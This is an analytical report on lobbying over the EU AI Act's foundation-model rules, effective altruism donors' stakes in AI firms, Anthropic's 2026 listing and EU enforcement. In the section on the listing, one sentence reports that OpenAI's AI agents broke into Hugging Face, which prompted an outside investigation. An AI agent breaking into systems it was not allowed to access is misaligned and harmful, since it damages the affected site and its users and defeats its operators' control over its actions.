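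Under the joint paper, a company that left a failed bias test out of its model's data sheet would face no consequences. If many companies did the same for long enough, officials could begin studying whether to introduce a fine. Bareis asked how a rule without enforcement could be mandatory.

According to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*, the three governments argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, had made the same case on 16 November in a post that the programmer Simon Willison quoted. He compared a foundation model to an engine, or to the programming language C, noting that governments ban malware written in C but don't regulate the language.

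The Future of Life Institute replied that companies sell access to these models, so the models are already products, and repeated that flaws in a model pass into the products built on it. It added that data sheets of this kind had existed since 2019 and relied on developers' own assessments. It also said the Commission had been powerless when Twitter left a voluntary code on disinformation.

The two sides had a real disagreement about where in the chain to put the duty, and they could have argued about it without discussing each other's funders. Mensch's comparison is weaker than it looks, because a model's developer shapes much of its behaviour in training, while the designers of C don't choose what programs written in it will do. The comparison is stronger as an argument against rules that apply to a model regardless of how it is used.

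The joint paper mattered because the three countries behind it have nearly half the EU's population and, under the Council's voting rules, needed only one more government to block the law. But the law also needed the Parliament's approval. An official there called the paper "a declaration of war", and Voss, who had thought the March proposal too strict, said "We cannot accept" it.

### Who lobbied the negotiators

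Mistral had unusual access to policymakers for a company that was only a few months old and had about 20 employees. Just over two months after its creation, its representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission department that handles digital policy. Its leaders and Stanislas Polu, the founder of another French AI company, also dined with President Macron. Polu wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen "the highest instance of the state" make an announcement based on it the next. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) took this as evidence of influence on the French position. It is better evidence than anyone has produced about the donors, though Polu, as quoted, did not say that the announcement concerned the AI Act.

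Cédric O ran Mistral's relations with the EU. He was France's secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022 and became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023. That summer he helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. In October he said that, depending on its final shape, the Act "could kill Mistral" (VentureBeat).

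Aleph Alpha, a German developer with money from SAP and Bosch, had 12 meetings between June and November with ministers and state secretaries, including the chancellor, Olaf Scholz. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the whole cabinet at a retreat in August. In lobbying papers obtained by the campaign group LobbyControl, the company argued that the law should regulate applications, not models. The German government later took that position. But OpenAI had made the same argument to EU officials in 2022 and Microsoft in March 2023, so German officials could have heard it from several sources. They also had their own motives. In April an internal memo at the economy ministry had recommended making the ministry "visible" on AI because of all the press coverage.

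The large American firms lobbied over details. Google and Microsoft sent governments papers objecting to requirements to disclose copyrighted training data and report environmental effects. Meta sent a 134-page table with its preferred wording beside the three official texts. The American government also suggested edits, including one that would require the experts who check foundation models to be only "sufficiently" independent.

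Corporate Europe Observatory counted the meetings that MEPs and senior Commission officials had registered on AI up to the autumn of 2023.

| Who held the meetings | Total on AI | With industry and trade associations | With civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEPs | 277 | 185 (67%) | About 10% |
| Commissioners and senior officials | 97 | 84 (87%) | 12 (12%) |

The group later put industry's share of the Commission's meetings for the whole of 2023 at 78%. The totals cover every part of the law, including the rules on AI in employment that Uber was complaining about, so they overstate how much lobbying concerned foundation models. They still give an upper limit for the donors' access in Brussels. Even if donor-funded groups had held all 12 of the civil society meetings at the Commission, which is very unlikely, industry would have had seven times as many, including ten held by Google.

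The counts also leave out Paris and Berlin, where Mistral and Aleph Alpha lobbied most effectively, so a tally of Brussels meetings would make Mistral's influence look minor.

Many kinds of groups campaigned for binding rules. Copyright holders wanted developers to disclose what they had trained on, and about 80 French cultural organisations wrote to their government to oppose its position. Small software firms didn't want to carry the legal burden for models they hadn't built. On 28 November, AI experts wrote to the German government, saying that dropping foundation models from the Act would make it "a historic failure". Digital-rights groups wanted more than the Parliament had offered. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights complained that the Parliament's text covered these systems only "to a limited extent".

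ControlAI, a group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, began campaigning against the exemption in November. It warned that the most powerful models would go unregulated, and it also took up the small firms' complaint about liability. ControlAI's *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* doesn't name a funder, so anyone who counts the campaign as donor-funded needs other evidence.

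### Accusations about motives

Politico had suggested in 2022 that Musk's name might make lawmakers nervous about the Future of Life Institute. A year later, there is little sign that it did. In press accounts of the joint paper, the three governments' arguments concern innovation, competition and what should be regulated. Mensch's post of 16 November does not mention funders. He later told the New York Times that talk of AI overtaking humans came from a "very religious" fascination (Fortune), but he was describing the heads of American technology companies.

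O came closest to making the allegation two and a half years later, when he testified under oath on 13 May 2026 to a French parliamentary inquiry into dependence on foreign technology. According to the transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), he said that the Commission "woke up" after "Elon Musk's letter" on the systemic risks of AI and decided that it urgently had to regulate large models. He presumably meant the Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023, which Musk signed. O did not mention the institute, its donors or effective altruism.

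His account doesn't fit the dates. The Council had agreed in December 2022 to cover general-purpose AI, and MEPs had been debating the subject since the summer of 2022. The duties for foundation models came from the Parliament, not the Commission. O also told the inquiry that the provisions he objected to first appeared in September 2023, but he had already helped start a letter that summer complaining about rules for foundation models. The pause letter can't have started the process, but it may well have added urgency, since it came out while MEPs were still writing their text.

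Some of the people most likely to raise effective altruism were on the institute's side in this dispute. In October, The Citizens had partly blamed effective altruism for the Bletchley agenda. A month later, Narayanan (2023) interviewed a Corporate Europe Observatory researcher for the group about technology companies' lobbying, in *The Big Tech Lobby Watering Down the EU AI Act*. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the focus on existential risk had been "useful to Big Tech firms too", but it did not accuse the institute of steering the law.

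It even took its estimate that about ten companies would fall into the October plan's upper tier from The Future Society, without mentioning that the institute had given that group a grant. The figure may be sound, but the organisation investigates who pays for expertise, so readers might have expected it to disclose the grant.

Mistral's opponents talked much more readily about interests. On 26 November the institute's president, Tegmark, argued with O on X and wrote that former officeholders "should not engage in political activities related to their former portfolio". Meyer's *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (2023) quoted Tegmark's side of the exchange but not O's. Around the same time Thierry Breton, the French commissioner in charge of the Act, told an audience in Marseille that Mistral was lobbying for its own business, not the public interest. HyScaler's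 *Empower Ambitions* (2023), a software company's summary of press coverage, reported that the institute's Mark Brakel agreed with Breton. An unnamed lobbyist for a French technology firm replied that Mistral did serve private interests but also made its work available to the public.

In December, French senators also criticised their government for neglecting copyright and for O's alleged influence on its position (PYMNTS's *French Senators Criticize Government's Role in EU AI Act Negotiations* (2023)). Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that France's transparency authority had barred O from lobbying his former government colleagues and from owning shares in technology companies. It also cited reports that his Mistral shares had earned him €23 million. No reply from O about the authority's restrictions was found.

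It also quoted O as saying in 2022, while still in office, "we need more regulation". When a deputy suggested in 2026 that his views had shifted with his job, he answered that his positions had not changed "by one iota". That answer is partly defensible, because someone can want more regulation of uses while opposing it for models, and he told the inquiry that he supports strict rules for risky uses, including AI for children, which is his current business. But the French government proposed duties for general-purpose systems in May 2022, the month he left it, and nobody has shown whether he had a part in that.

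The counter-charge grew stronger in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported that the two companies had been negotiating while Mistral was lobbying to soften the law. Mistral had presented itself as a European alternative to the American giants, though its backers already included Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft. No reply from Mistral was found. The overlap does not show that it was a front, since Mistral had its own reasons to want lighter rules.

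Mistral's shareholders stood to lose money if the law was strict, while Buterin, the institute's main donor, had no evident financial stake in the outcome, although he and the institute's board had strong opinions about it. This difference may be why pointing to the institute's funders would have been a poor tactic for O in particular.

### What the negotiators agreed

In late November, the Commission proposed a compromise that dropped the term "foundation model" and required makers of the most powerful "general-purpose AI models" to document them and accept official monitoring. Meyer called this "weak sauce" compared with the Parliament's version. The last trilogue began on 6 December. Negotiators had provisional terms on general-purpose AI by early the next morning, then spent much of the remaining time on police use of AI (IAPP). They announced a deal on the whole law on 9 December (Fortune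 (2023)).

The deal has two tiers. Developers of all general-purpose models must document them, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. Open-source models have broad exemptions unless they pose "systemic risk". Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

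A model falls into the upper tier by default if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations (additions or multiplications) to train it. A chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second would need about 800 years to reach that threshold, and a developer with 10,000 such chips would need about a month. The count doesn't depend on how many people use the model or what they use it for.

Training effort is an imperfect guide to danger, but a regulator can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. O complained to the inquiry that the threshold treats a model for studying clouds like one that recommends cat videos. A critic in Verfassungsblog (2023) worried instead that strong models could stay below the threshold, because developers were learning to make smaller models more capable. The critic called the rules "a tiger too toothless" for models below the threshold.

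| Text | Models covered | Main duties | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament, June | All foundation models | Documentation and reduction of foreseeable risks | Independent experts |
| Tiered plan, October | All, with an upper tier for very capable models | Basic duties for all, a risk strategy for the upper tier | Independent auditors for the upper tier |
| Joint paper, November | All foundation models | Data sheets under codes of conduct | No penalties at first |
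| Deal, December | All general-purpose models, with an upper tier above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation and copyright for all, testing and risk reduction for the upper tier | Supervision by the Commission |

The Future Society estimated that the October plan's upper tier would have covered about ten companies. In December, only GPT-4 was known to exceed the threshold, though Google's Gemini and one or two other models may also have done so. Neither Mistral nor Aleph Alpha had a model in that group, and both were content. Mistral's Mensch called the Act "perfectly manageable for us", and Aleph Alpha's Andrulis credited "significant improvements on the finish line".

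### How much the funded groups can claim

ControlAI lists among its achievements that it "defeated" the exemption. The exemption did fail, but ControlAI offers no draft or official's account linking this to its campaign. The Parliament had voted for binding rules in June, five months before the campaign began. By 21 November, three days after the joint paper became public, Table.Media reported that MEPs had rejected it. Some other governments also wanted rules for foundation models. Without the institute and ControlAI, the Parliament would very probably still have rejected the exemption, and the negotiators would have ended up with a compromise or with no law before the June 2024 European elections.

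It is more plausible that the funded groups shaped the upper tier, because people worried about catastrophe had reason to ask for tests of dangerous capabilities and copyright holders had no particular reason to. Concern about catastrophe had also grown in Brussels. Corporate Europe Observatory recalls that when the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed limits on AI "that people can no longer understand and control" in the Commission's expert group before 2020, nobody took him seriously, even though Jaan Tallinn was a member of the same group. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* points out that in September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of that May's extinction statement. A group that had received money from Open Philanthropy organised the statement, so the president was repeating a donor-funded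 message.

That evidence concerns a speech, and the Commission's compromise two months later was weaker than what the Parliament wanted. The upper tier also had other sources. Microsoft had asked for a focus on the most capable models, and President Biden's executive order of 30 October included a computing threshold ten times higher than the EU's 10²⁵. No published draft or testimony shows who first suggested the EU figure in Brussels.

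The negotiators dropped most of the duties that digital-rights groups cared about, including checks on fundamental rights, and kept an upper tier that suited people worried about catastrophe. A wish by France and Germany to protect their own companies would explain that choice more simply than the donors' influence, which a critic could see in it. The upper tier put no burden on those companies in 2023, whereas duties on every model would have applied to Mistral and Aleph Alpha from the start.

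## Did the focus on catastrophe serve the AI companies?

The December 2023 deal suited Mistral and Aleph Alpha, but neither had raised fears of extinction. Critics who say that talk of catastrophe serves the AI industry usually mean the American firms, above all OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those firms did benefit from the effective altruism movement, whose donors invested early in Anthropic and funded a group that promoted the voluntary safety policies the companies preferred to law. The rest of the argument is weaker, because most of the funded groups wanted binding rules that the companies resisted, and experiments found no consistent sign that stories about extinction make people care less about present harms.

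### The argument and its opposite

Critics argue that donors who worry about extinction hold shares in AI companies, so they gain when those companies do well. The groups they fund talk about a distant catastrophe, the critics say, and ministers then spend less time on harms that people suffer now, such as biased hiring software. The groups also propose licences or compulsory tests for powerful models, which rich companies can afford but small rivals can't. In the critics' view, the result would be regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it regulates, or another narrow group, instead of the public.

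It is standard economics that a fixed licensing cost burdens small companies more than large ones. Suppose a licence costs £5 million a year in tests and paperwork. A company with £5 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the licence. A start-up with £10 million in revenue would have to spend half, and would probably give up. The large company might even welcome the rule, because having one fewer competitor would be worth more to it than the licence costs.

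Officials in the Trump administration and their allies make the opposite charge. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, Sankar (2026) told American readers that the movement's followers were "trying to restrict your access" to the century's most important technology, and compared them to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard. Sankar is an executive at Palantir, which sells AI software to governments and has its own reasons to oppose restrictions. According to Forlini, critics of the administration say its attacks on effective altruism are themselves a distraction from the public's growing concern about AI.

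A rule can shrink the AI industry and still help its largest firms if it raises everyone's costs and drives the small ones out, though it can't leave a single firm such as OpenAI both richer and poorer. The two charges can also be true of different years. Donors could have helped Anthropic to start in 2021 and then paid for campaigns in 2023 that its competitors hated. But the charges can't both be true of a rule that applies only to the biggest developers, like the upper tier of the EU's AI Act, which burdened a few American firms and spared Mistral.

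### What the donors owned

Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried all bought shares in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit, was a grant and came with no shares.

| Donor and company | What the money bought | Position at the time of the Bletchley summit | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn, DeepMind | An early shareholding | None | Google bought the company in 2014 |
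| Tallinn, Anthropic | Shares in a $124 million funding round that he led in 2021 | Shareholder | No record of a sale found |
| Moskovitz, Anthropic | Shares in the same round | Shareholder | Moved to a non-profit in early 2025 |
| FTX, Anthropic | Shares for about $500 million in 2022 | Held by the bankruptcy estate | The estate sold them in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors |
| Open Philanthropy, OpenAI | A seat on the board from 2017, but no shares | None | Its director, Holden Karnofsky, left the board in 2021 |

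Open Philanthropy made the OpenAI grant mainly to gain a say in how the company handled safety. The donor was trying to influence the company, which is the reverse of what the capture argument requires. The attempt does not seem to have worked. Moskovitz fell out with OpenAI's leaders as the company became more commercial, according to a New York Times report that Matrice Jacobine (2026) reproduced in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. But the grant did help OpenAI grow, and a critic can fairly say that the movement helped build what it warns about.

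In 2023, two of the donors had a financial reason to want Anthropic to prosper. That October, Politico reported that Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, also sat on Anthropic's board. No reply from Muehlhauser was found. Board members owe a duty to their company, so his seat was a clearer conflict of interest than Moskovitz's shares, whatever grants he approved.

It is harder to find a policy that the shares explain. Tallinn sat on the board of the Future of Life Institute when it published its pause letter in March 2023. A six-month pause might have helped Anthropic catch up with OpenAI, which was ahead at the time, but it would also have stopped Anthropic from overtaking anyone, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, didn't sign the letter. Tallinn was uneasy about the investment. He told the news site Semafor that year that having a company focused on safety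 was good, but that starting one also spread the technology.

Moskovitz now says that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. He told the New York Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing". The couple gave up their stake so that they would not profit personally from selling it. This removes their personal motive, but a charity that holds billions of dollars in Anthropic shares still gains if the price rises. Their spokesman would not name the non-profit that received the shares, so outsiders cannot check which groups it funds.

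### What the listing means for future grants

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values that pledge at $112 billion. Compact, an American opinion magazine hostile to effective altruism, counted $1.25 billion in giving by six EA-aligned grantmakers in 2025. The founders' pledge would fund about ninety years of grants at that rate.

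Much of the money may go elsewhere. The US Treasury secretary said at least one founder would give to a savings scheme for American children, and most of the founders' plans are not public. The company's 5,300 employees will also have money to give, though many can't sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, told Pollard it had spent months preparing to grow, and the head of a wild-animal charity expected new support for animal causes. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July because it expected more funding for that kind of work.

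Anthropic has also committed 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing price, to a fund for public benefit. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), none of the fund's Anthropic shares will pay for lobbying or political giving "in the US or abroad". The promise doesn't cover personal donations by founders and employees. It also allows grants to university centres, think tanks and fellowships, which is where the donors' money went in Britain.

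The forecasts of a boom depend on share prices staying high. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) predicted that the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create the world's largest charitable organisations. *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (Dina, 2026) had made a similar forecast for the effective-altruist movement in August. OpenAI has since decided to delay its listing. Anthropic closed its first day at about $1.76 trillion, but nine days later *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) put its value closer to $1 trillion. At exactly $1 trillion, the founders' pledge would be worth a third less than at the listing price, a loss of about $37 billion.

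If a strict new law had caused the fall, every group hoping for a share of the $37 billion would have had a reason to regret the law, including groups that exist to call for strict laws. This is the strongest form of the financial argument, and it applies far more to the coming years than to 2023.

Stan gives an example of how tangled these ties have become. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the company brought in two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood Research, which is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Redwood therefore depends on a funder that expects to grow from AI wealth, much of it from OpenAI's main rival. There is no evidence that this affected the investigation, and any bias could as easily run against OpenAI as in its favour.

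### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

The claim about attention is at least partly testable. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, that described AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across topics.

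Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated whether AI was capable of causing each. Hoes and Gilardi came to think this question mixed up two things, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The third experiment included all the questions.

As one would expect, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause extinction by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction argument is right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time.

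| Sample | What participants rated about immediate harms | Effect of the extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| February, 3,000 Americans | AI's capability to cause them, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| May, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | Likelihood, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| May, same people | Impact, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| June, 4,800 Americans | Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
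| June, same people | Capability, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| June, same people | Likelihood, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| June, same people | Impact, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large by chance if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, some of which would look true by chance, so they adjusted their p-values upwards.

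Six of the seven effects are positive, including the only one that clearly passes the test. That one came in February, when people who read about extinction became slightly more worried about AI's capability to cause immediate harm. The exception is a 0.42-point fall in the impact rating in May, which narrowly failed the test. The fall didn't reappear in June with a larger sample, but that sample was entirely American, and Hoes and Gilardi surveyed Britons only in May. The result is therefore a little less reassuring about British policy than the paper's title suggests.

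Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Yet they rated the impact of the two about the same, which suggests that a ten-point scale doesn't capture how much worse extinction would be than a biased hiring tool. The experiments also measured people's reactions to a handful of headlines in one sitting, whereas the British press covered the subject for months in 2023. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the results, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

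### Public concern and ministers' time

Even a perfect survey would not settle the argument about policy, because people can rate every worry on a list ten out of ten, but a government has only so many officials and can pass only so many bills. A 2023 essay in The Wire, an Indian news site, made the point that people could attend to both kinds of risk in theory, but in practice "money and attention are finite".

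A focus on extinction could take officials away from other AI problems without making them any less worried about those problems. Suppose a ministry has 30 officials writing rules for hiring software, and in June the minister moves 20 of them to organise a summit on extinction. All 30 may still say in a survey that they worry about hiring software as much as ever, but two-thirds of the work on it has stopped. Checking whether something like this happened in London would require figures for how many officials and how much money went to each subject before and after June 2023. No such comparison was found, from the government or from its critics.

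*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, similarly concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple version of the distraction argument as applied to individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It discusses their result alongside work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

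Existential risk certainly took up some of ministers' time. The philosopher Huw Price observed in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a Nature editorial against "AI doomsday" talk, that the question was being discussed in the White House and Downing Street. Price has an interest here, as a co-founder of the Cambridge centre that Tallinn helped to start, but his observation is correct. Attention was also limited at Bletchley, where no trade union had a place and officials added the topic of bias to the programme late.

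Besides the summit, the critics need an example of a rule on present harms that ministers would have made if they hadn't been thinking about extinction. Such a rule is hard to find in Britain, because ministers had decided against new legislation before they took up extinction, and they didn't legislate on that either. In the EU, most of the AI Act deals with uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and those provisions survived the arguments over large models. The critics' best European example is the loss of most fundamental-rights checks on general-purpose models in the December 2023 deal, but companies' lobbying explains that better than fear of extinction does.

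*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the distraction argument into its supposed effects and examines whether each one happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it drew attention from present harms. For example, it offers a simpler explanation for the boom in AI investment, namely that ChatGPT caused both the boom and the fear. It accepts that talk of extinction could distract people if it concerned only imaginary future systems and played down current harms. One of its authors, Risto Uuk, is the policy researcher who lobbied for the Future of Life Institute in Brussels. The reasoning about ChatGPT is still sound, because the dates support it.

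### Where the funded groups and the companies agreed

If the funded groups had been working for the companies, both should have wanted the same policies. In 2023, their positions overlapped most on the proposals that would have burdened the companies least.

| Proposal | Funded groups | Leading AI companies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause | The Future of Life Institute asked for it | None paused | No government adopted it |
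| Statement on extinction | The Center for AI Safety organised it | The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed | The British government echoed it |
| Government testing of new models | The Centre for Long-Term Resilience wanted access to information | Agreed to testing | Voluntary agreements |
| Binding EU rules for foundation models | The Future of Life Institute campaigned for them | Google, Microsoft and OpenAI wanted them narrower or gone | Binding rules, weaker than the Parliament's |
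| Voluntary scaling policies | Divided | In favour | Companies wrote their own |

The table omits licensing because neither Britain nor the EU introduced it. But Sam Altman of OpenAI asked American senators in May 2023 for an agency to license powerful models, and *Frontier AI Regulation*, the paper that company staff and donor-funded researchers wrote together that July, included licences among its options. This is the best evidence for the capture argument, because a company leader and the movement's experts both favoured a rule that could have kept out newcomers.

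Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, told Politico in October 2023 that rules for the most powerful models would burden companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and so help smaller ones that build less dangerous systems. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had advised the Biden White House, replied that limits on who may work on "risky" AI would give today's leading companies an advantage. Which of them is right depends on how officials write the rule. If the rule uses a threshold set by computing power, it costs a start-up nothing until the start-up trains a very large model, so Levine's argument holds when the rule takes effect. His argument weakens as the start-up grows, because it then has to pay for tests at about the time it becomes a serious competitor.

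Altman was less keen on regulation once legislators were drafting a law. In the same month as his Senate testimony, he warned that OpenAI might leave Europe if the AI Act proved too burdensome. A company that expected strict rules to protect it would have had no reason to make this threat. OpenAI also lobbied in Brussels for lighter obligations. Altman's support for licences may have been sincere, or he may have voiced it because it carried little risk while Congress showed no sign of acting.

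### The dispute over scaling policies

The most revealing disagreement at Bletchley was over voluntary scaling policies. In these policies, a company states in advance which abilities in a model would be dangerous and what it will do if tests find them. For example, the company might promise that if a model can give real help to someone making a biological weapon, it will stop training larger models until it can protect that one against theft. The company keeps training larger models until a test finds such an ability.

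ARC Evals, the testing group at Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, helped develop the idea and promoted it. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. The British government then asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before the summit, and put "responsible capability scaling" first on its own list of good practices.

ControlAI and Conjecture campaigned against this. Conjecture is a London AI company that works on making AI systems controllable, and its former head of policy, Andrea Miotti, founded ControlAI. They objected that the companies were setting their own limits, could change them later, and would keep racing in the meantime. They wanted governments to stop the development of more powerful systems rather than endorse a plan for continuing it. Conjecture was on the summit's guest list.

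Donors also funded the less accommodating side, which complicates the critics' argument. Conjecture had named Bankman-Fried among its investors in 2022, and Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, had owned shares in it. Christiano did not think scaling policies were enough. He wrote that October that a well-enforced global pause would reduce the risk further if the world could agree on one, and defended the policies as a step towards regulation.

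The companies got what they wanted. They published their policies before the summit, and ministers left binding commitments for later meetings. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write policies of this kind. This is the clearest case in which a donor-funded group's work served the companies. ARC Evals gave them a respectable alternative to legislation, though British ministers had no plans to legislate.

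The connection between the funders and this policy later became closer. Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, joined Anthropic in January 2025. The company told Fortune (2025) that he was working on its scaling policy. In November, Carlsmith (2025), another senior figure at Open Philanthropy, announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* a move to help design the character of the company's AI model, Claude.

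### Critics inside the safety movement

Some of the harshest criticism of these ties comes from people who fear extinction themselves. On the day of Anthropic's listing, Williams argued that effective altruism had become too close to the AI companies and "too open to handing the future to AI". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". More than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. They included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company in September over safety.

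An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" and was still committed to that aim. Its leaders have also played down their connection with the movement. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism" and thought it a bit outdated. That may be true of her own views, but it leaves out that three of the movement's largest donors were among Anthropic's early investors.

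Effective altruists and their allies are now so split that it is hard to describe them as a single movement that serves the industry. They work for Anthropic, fund its critics and protest outside its offices. The problem that Williams describes remains, though. People who hope for a job or a grant from a company's founders may criticise it less, and journalists hear instead from those who have decided to criticise it loudly.

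The listing is also a small test of the theory that fear of extinction is good marketing. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Mowshowitz (2026), who takes extinction seriously, complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, that the company mentioned the danger only briefly and tried to sound as normal as possible. Lawyers shape such documents, so the tone is not proof of what the founders think. Still, a company that believed fear attracted money would have had good reason to say more about the danger in its prospectus.

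In September, two months before the listing, Dario Amodei and Altman both called for AI development to slow down (Huo, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will not slow down alone, and it tells investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to improve its own AI.

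## Do people with effective-altruist ties shape how the EU enforces the AI Act?

People with ties to effective altruism or its donors advise the European Commission on enforcing the AI Act, and some of them helped write the code of practice that most large developers follow. A journalist wrote in March 2026 that such people also make up much of the enforcement unit, but public records neither confirm nor refute this. The code puts more weight on catastrophe than the Act's text. But the Commission took its first enforcement steps in response to accidents that would have worried any regulator.

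### The MLex commentary

On 25 March 2026 MLex, a news service for lawyers and lobbyists, published a comment piece by its reporter Luca Bertuzzi, *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Bertuzzi wrote that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit "have effective altruism links" and that the movement's catastrophe-focused agenda "holds increasing sway". The piece described effective altruism and a tradition of AI ethics based on human rights as two camps competing to decide which risks come first.

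Only subscribers can read the rest of the MLex article. The public opening names no official, gives no number and doesn't explain what counts as a link. In a unit of about 40 people, "many" could mean eight or thirty, and a link could mean having worked for five years at a donor-funded institute or having attended one student conference. Bertuzzi wrote only that the agenda "could influence" how the Commission regulates AI companies. No public reply from the Commission was found.

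Bertuzzi may well be right, since a specialist reporter in Brussels meets officials whom outsiders don't. But anyone without a subscription has to check the claim against other records, which cover the Office's advisers much better than its staff.

### What the AI Office can do

Safety is one of six units in the AI Office, according to the European Commission, and a separate unit handles regulation and compliance. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told a Polish MEP in 2026 that the Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 worked in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity" (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36, and McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks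 with a new team*, reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. These figures probably overlap.

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model, order changes and impose fines (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with €20 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €600 million, and one with €100 million up to €15 million. The Commission can also take a model off the European market.

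The Commission imposes the fines, and a company can challenge one in the EU's Court of Justice, so no group in the safety unit could punish a developer by itself. The unit has more freedom earlier, when it chooses what to test. Suppose a new model gives a novice useful help with a dangerous virus and also marks down women's job applications, and the unit has six evaluators free. Someone must decide which problem they test first, and the Act doesn't set the order. An official's background could affect that decision a good deal, and nobody outside would see its influence.

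### How people get in

Commission staff must be EU citizens, and recruitment takes months. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, published in autumn 2025, found salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in recent advertisements, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn seven figures. At least two people had left the Office that year for Britain's AI Security Institute, which can pay more and hire from almost any country.

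Transformer also named three early members of the safety unit: Jan Brauner, who came from Oxford University and RAND, an American research organisation; Simon Möller, from Google; and Friederike Grosse-Holz, from the AI Security Institute. RAND has taken Open Philanthropy grants for AI work, so a loose definition would make Brauner EA-linked through a former employer. The same definition would make Möller Google-linked, but it is hard to predict from either label how an official will treat a case.

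The safety unit had no permanent head when Transformer's article came out. MLex's *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* reported that Delescluse later filled the vacancy. No tie between him and effective altruism was found.

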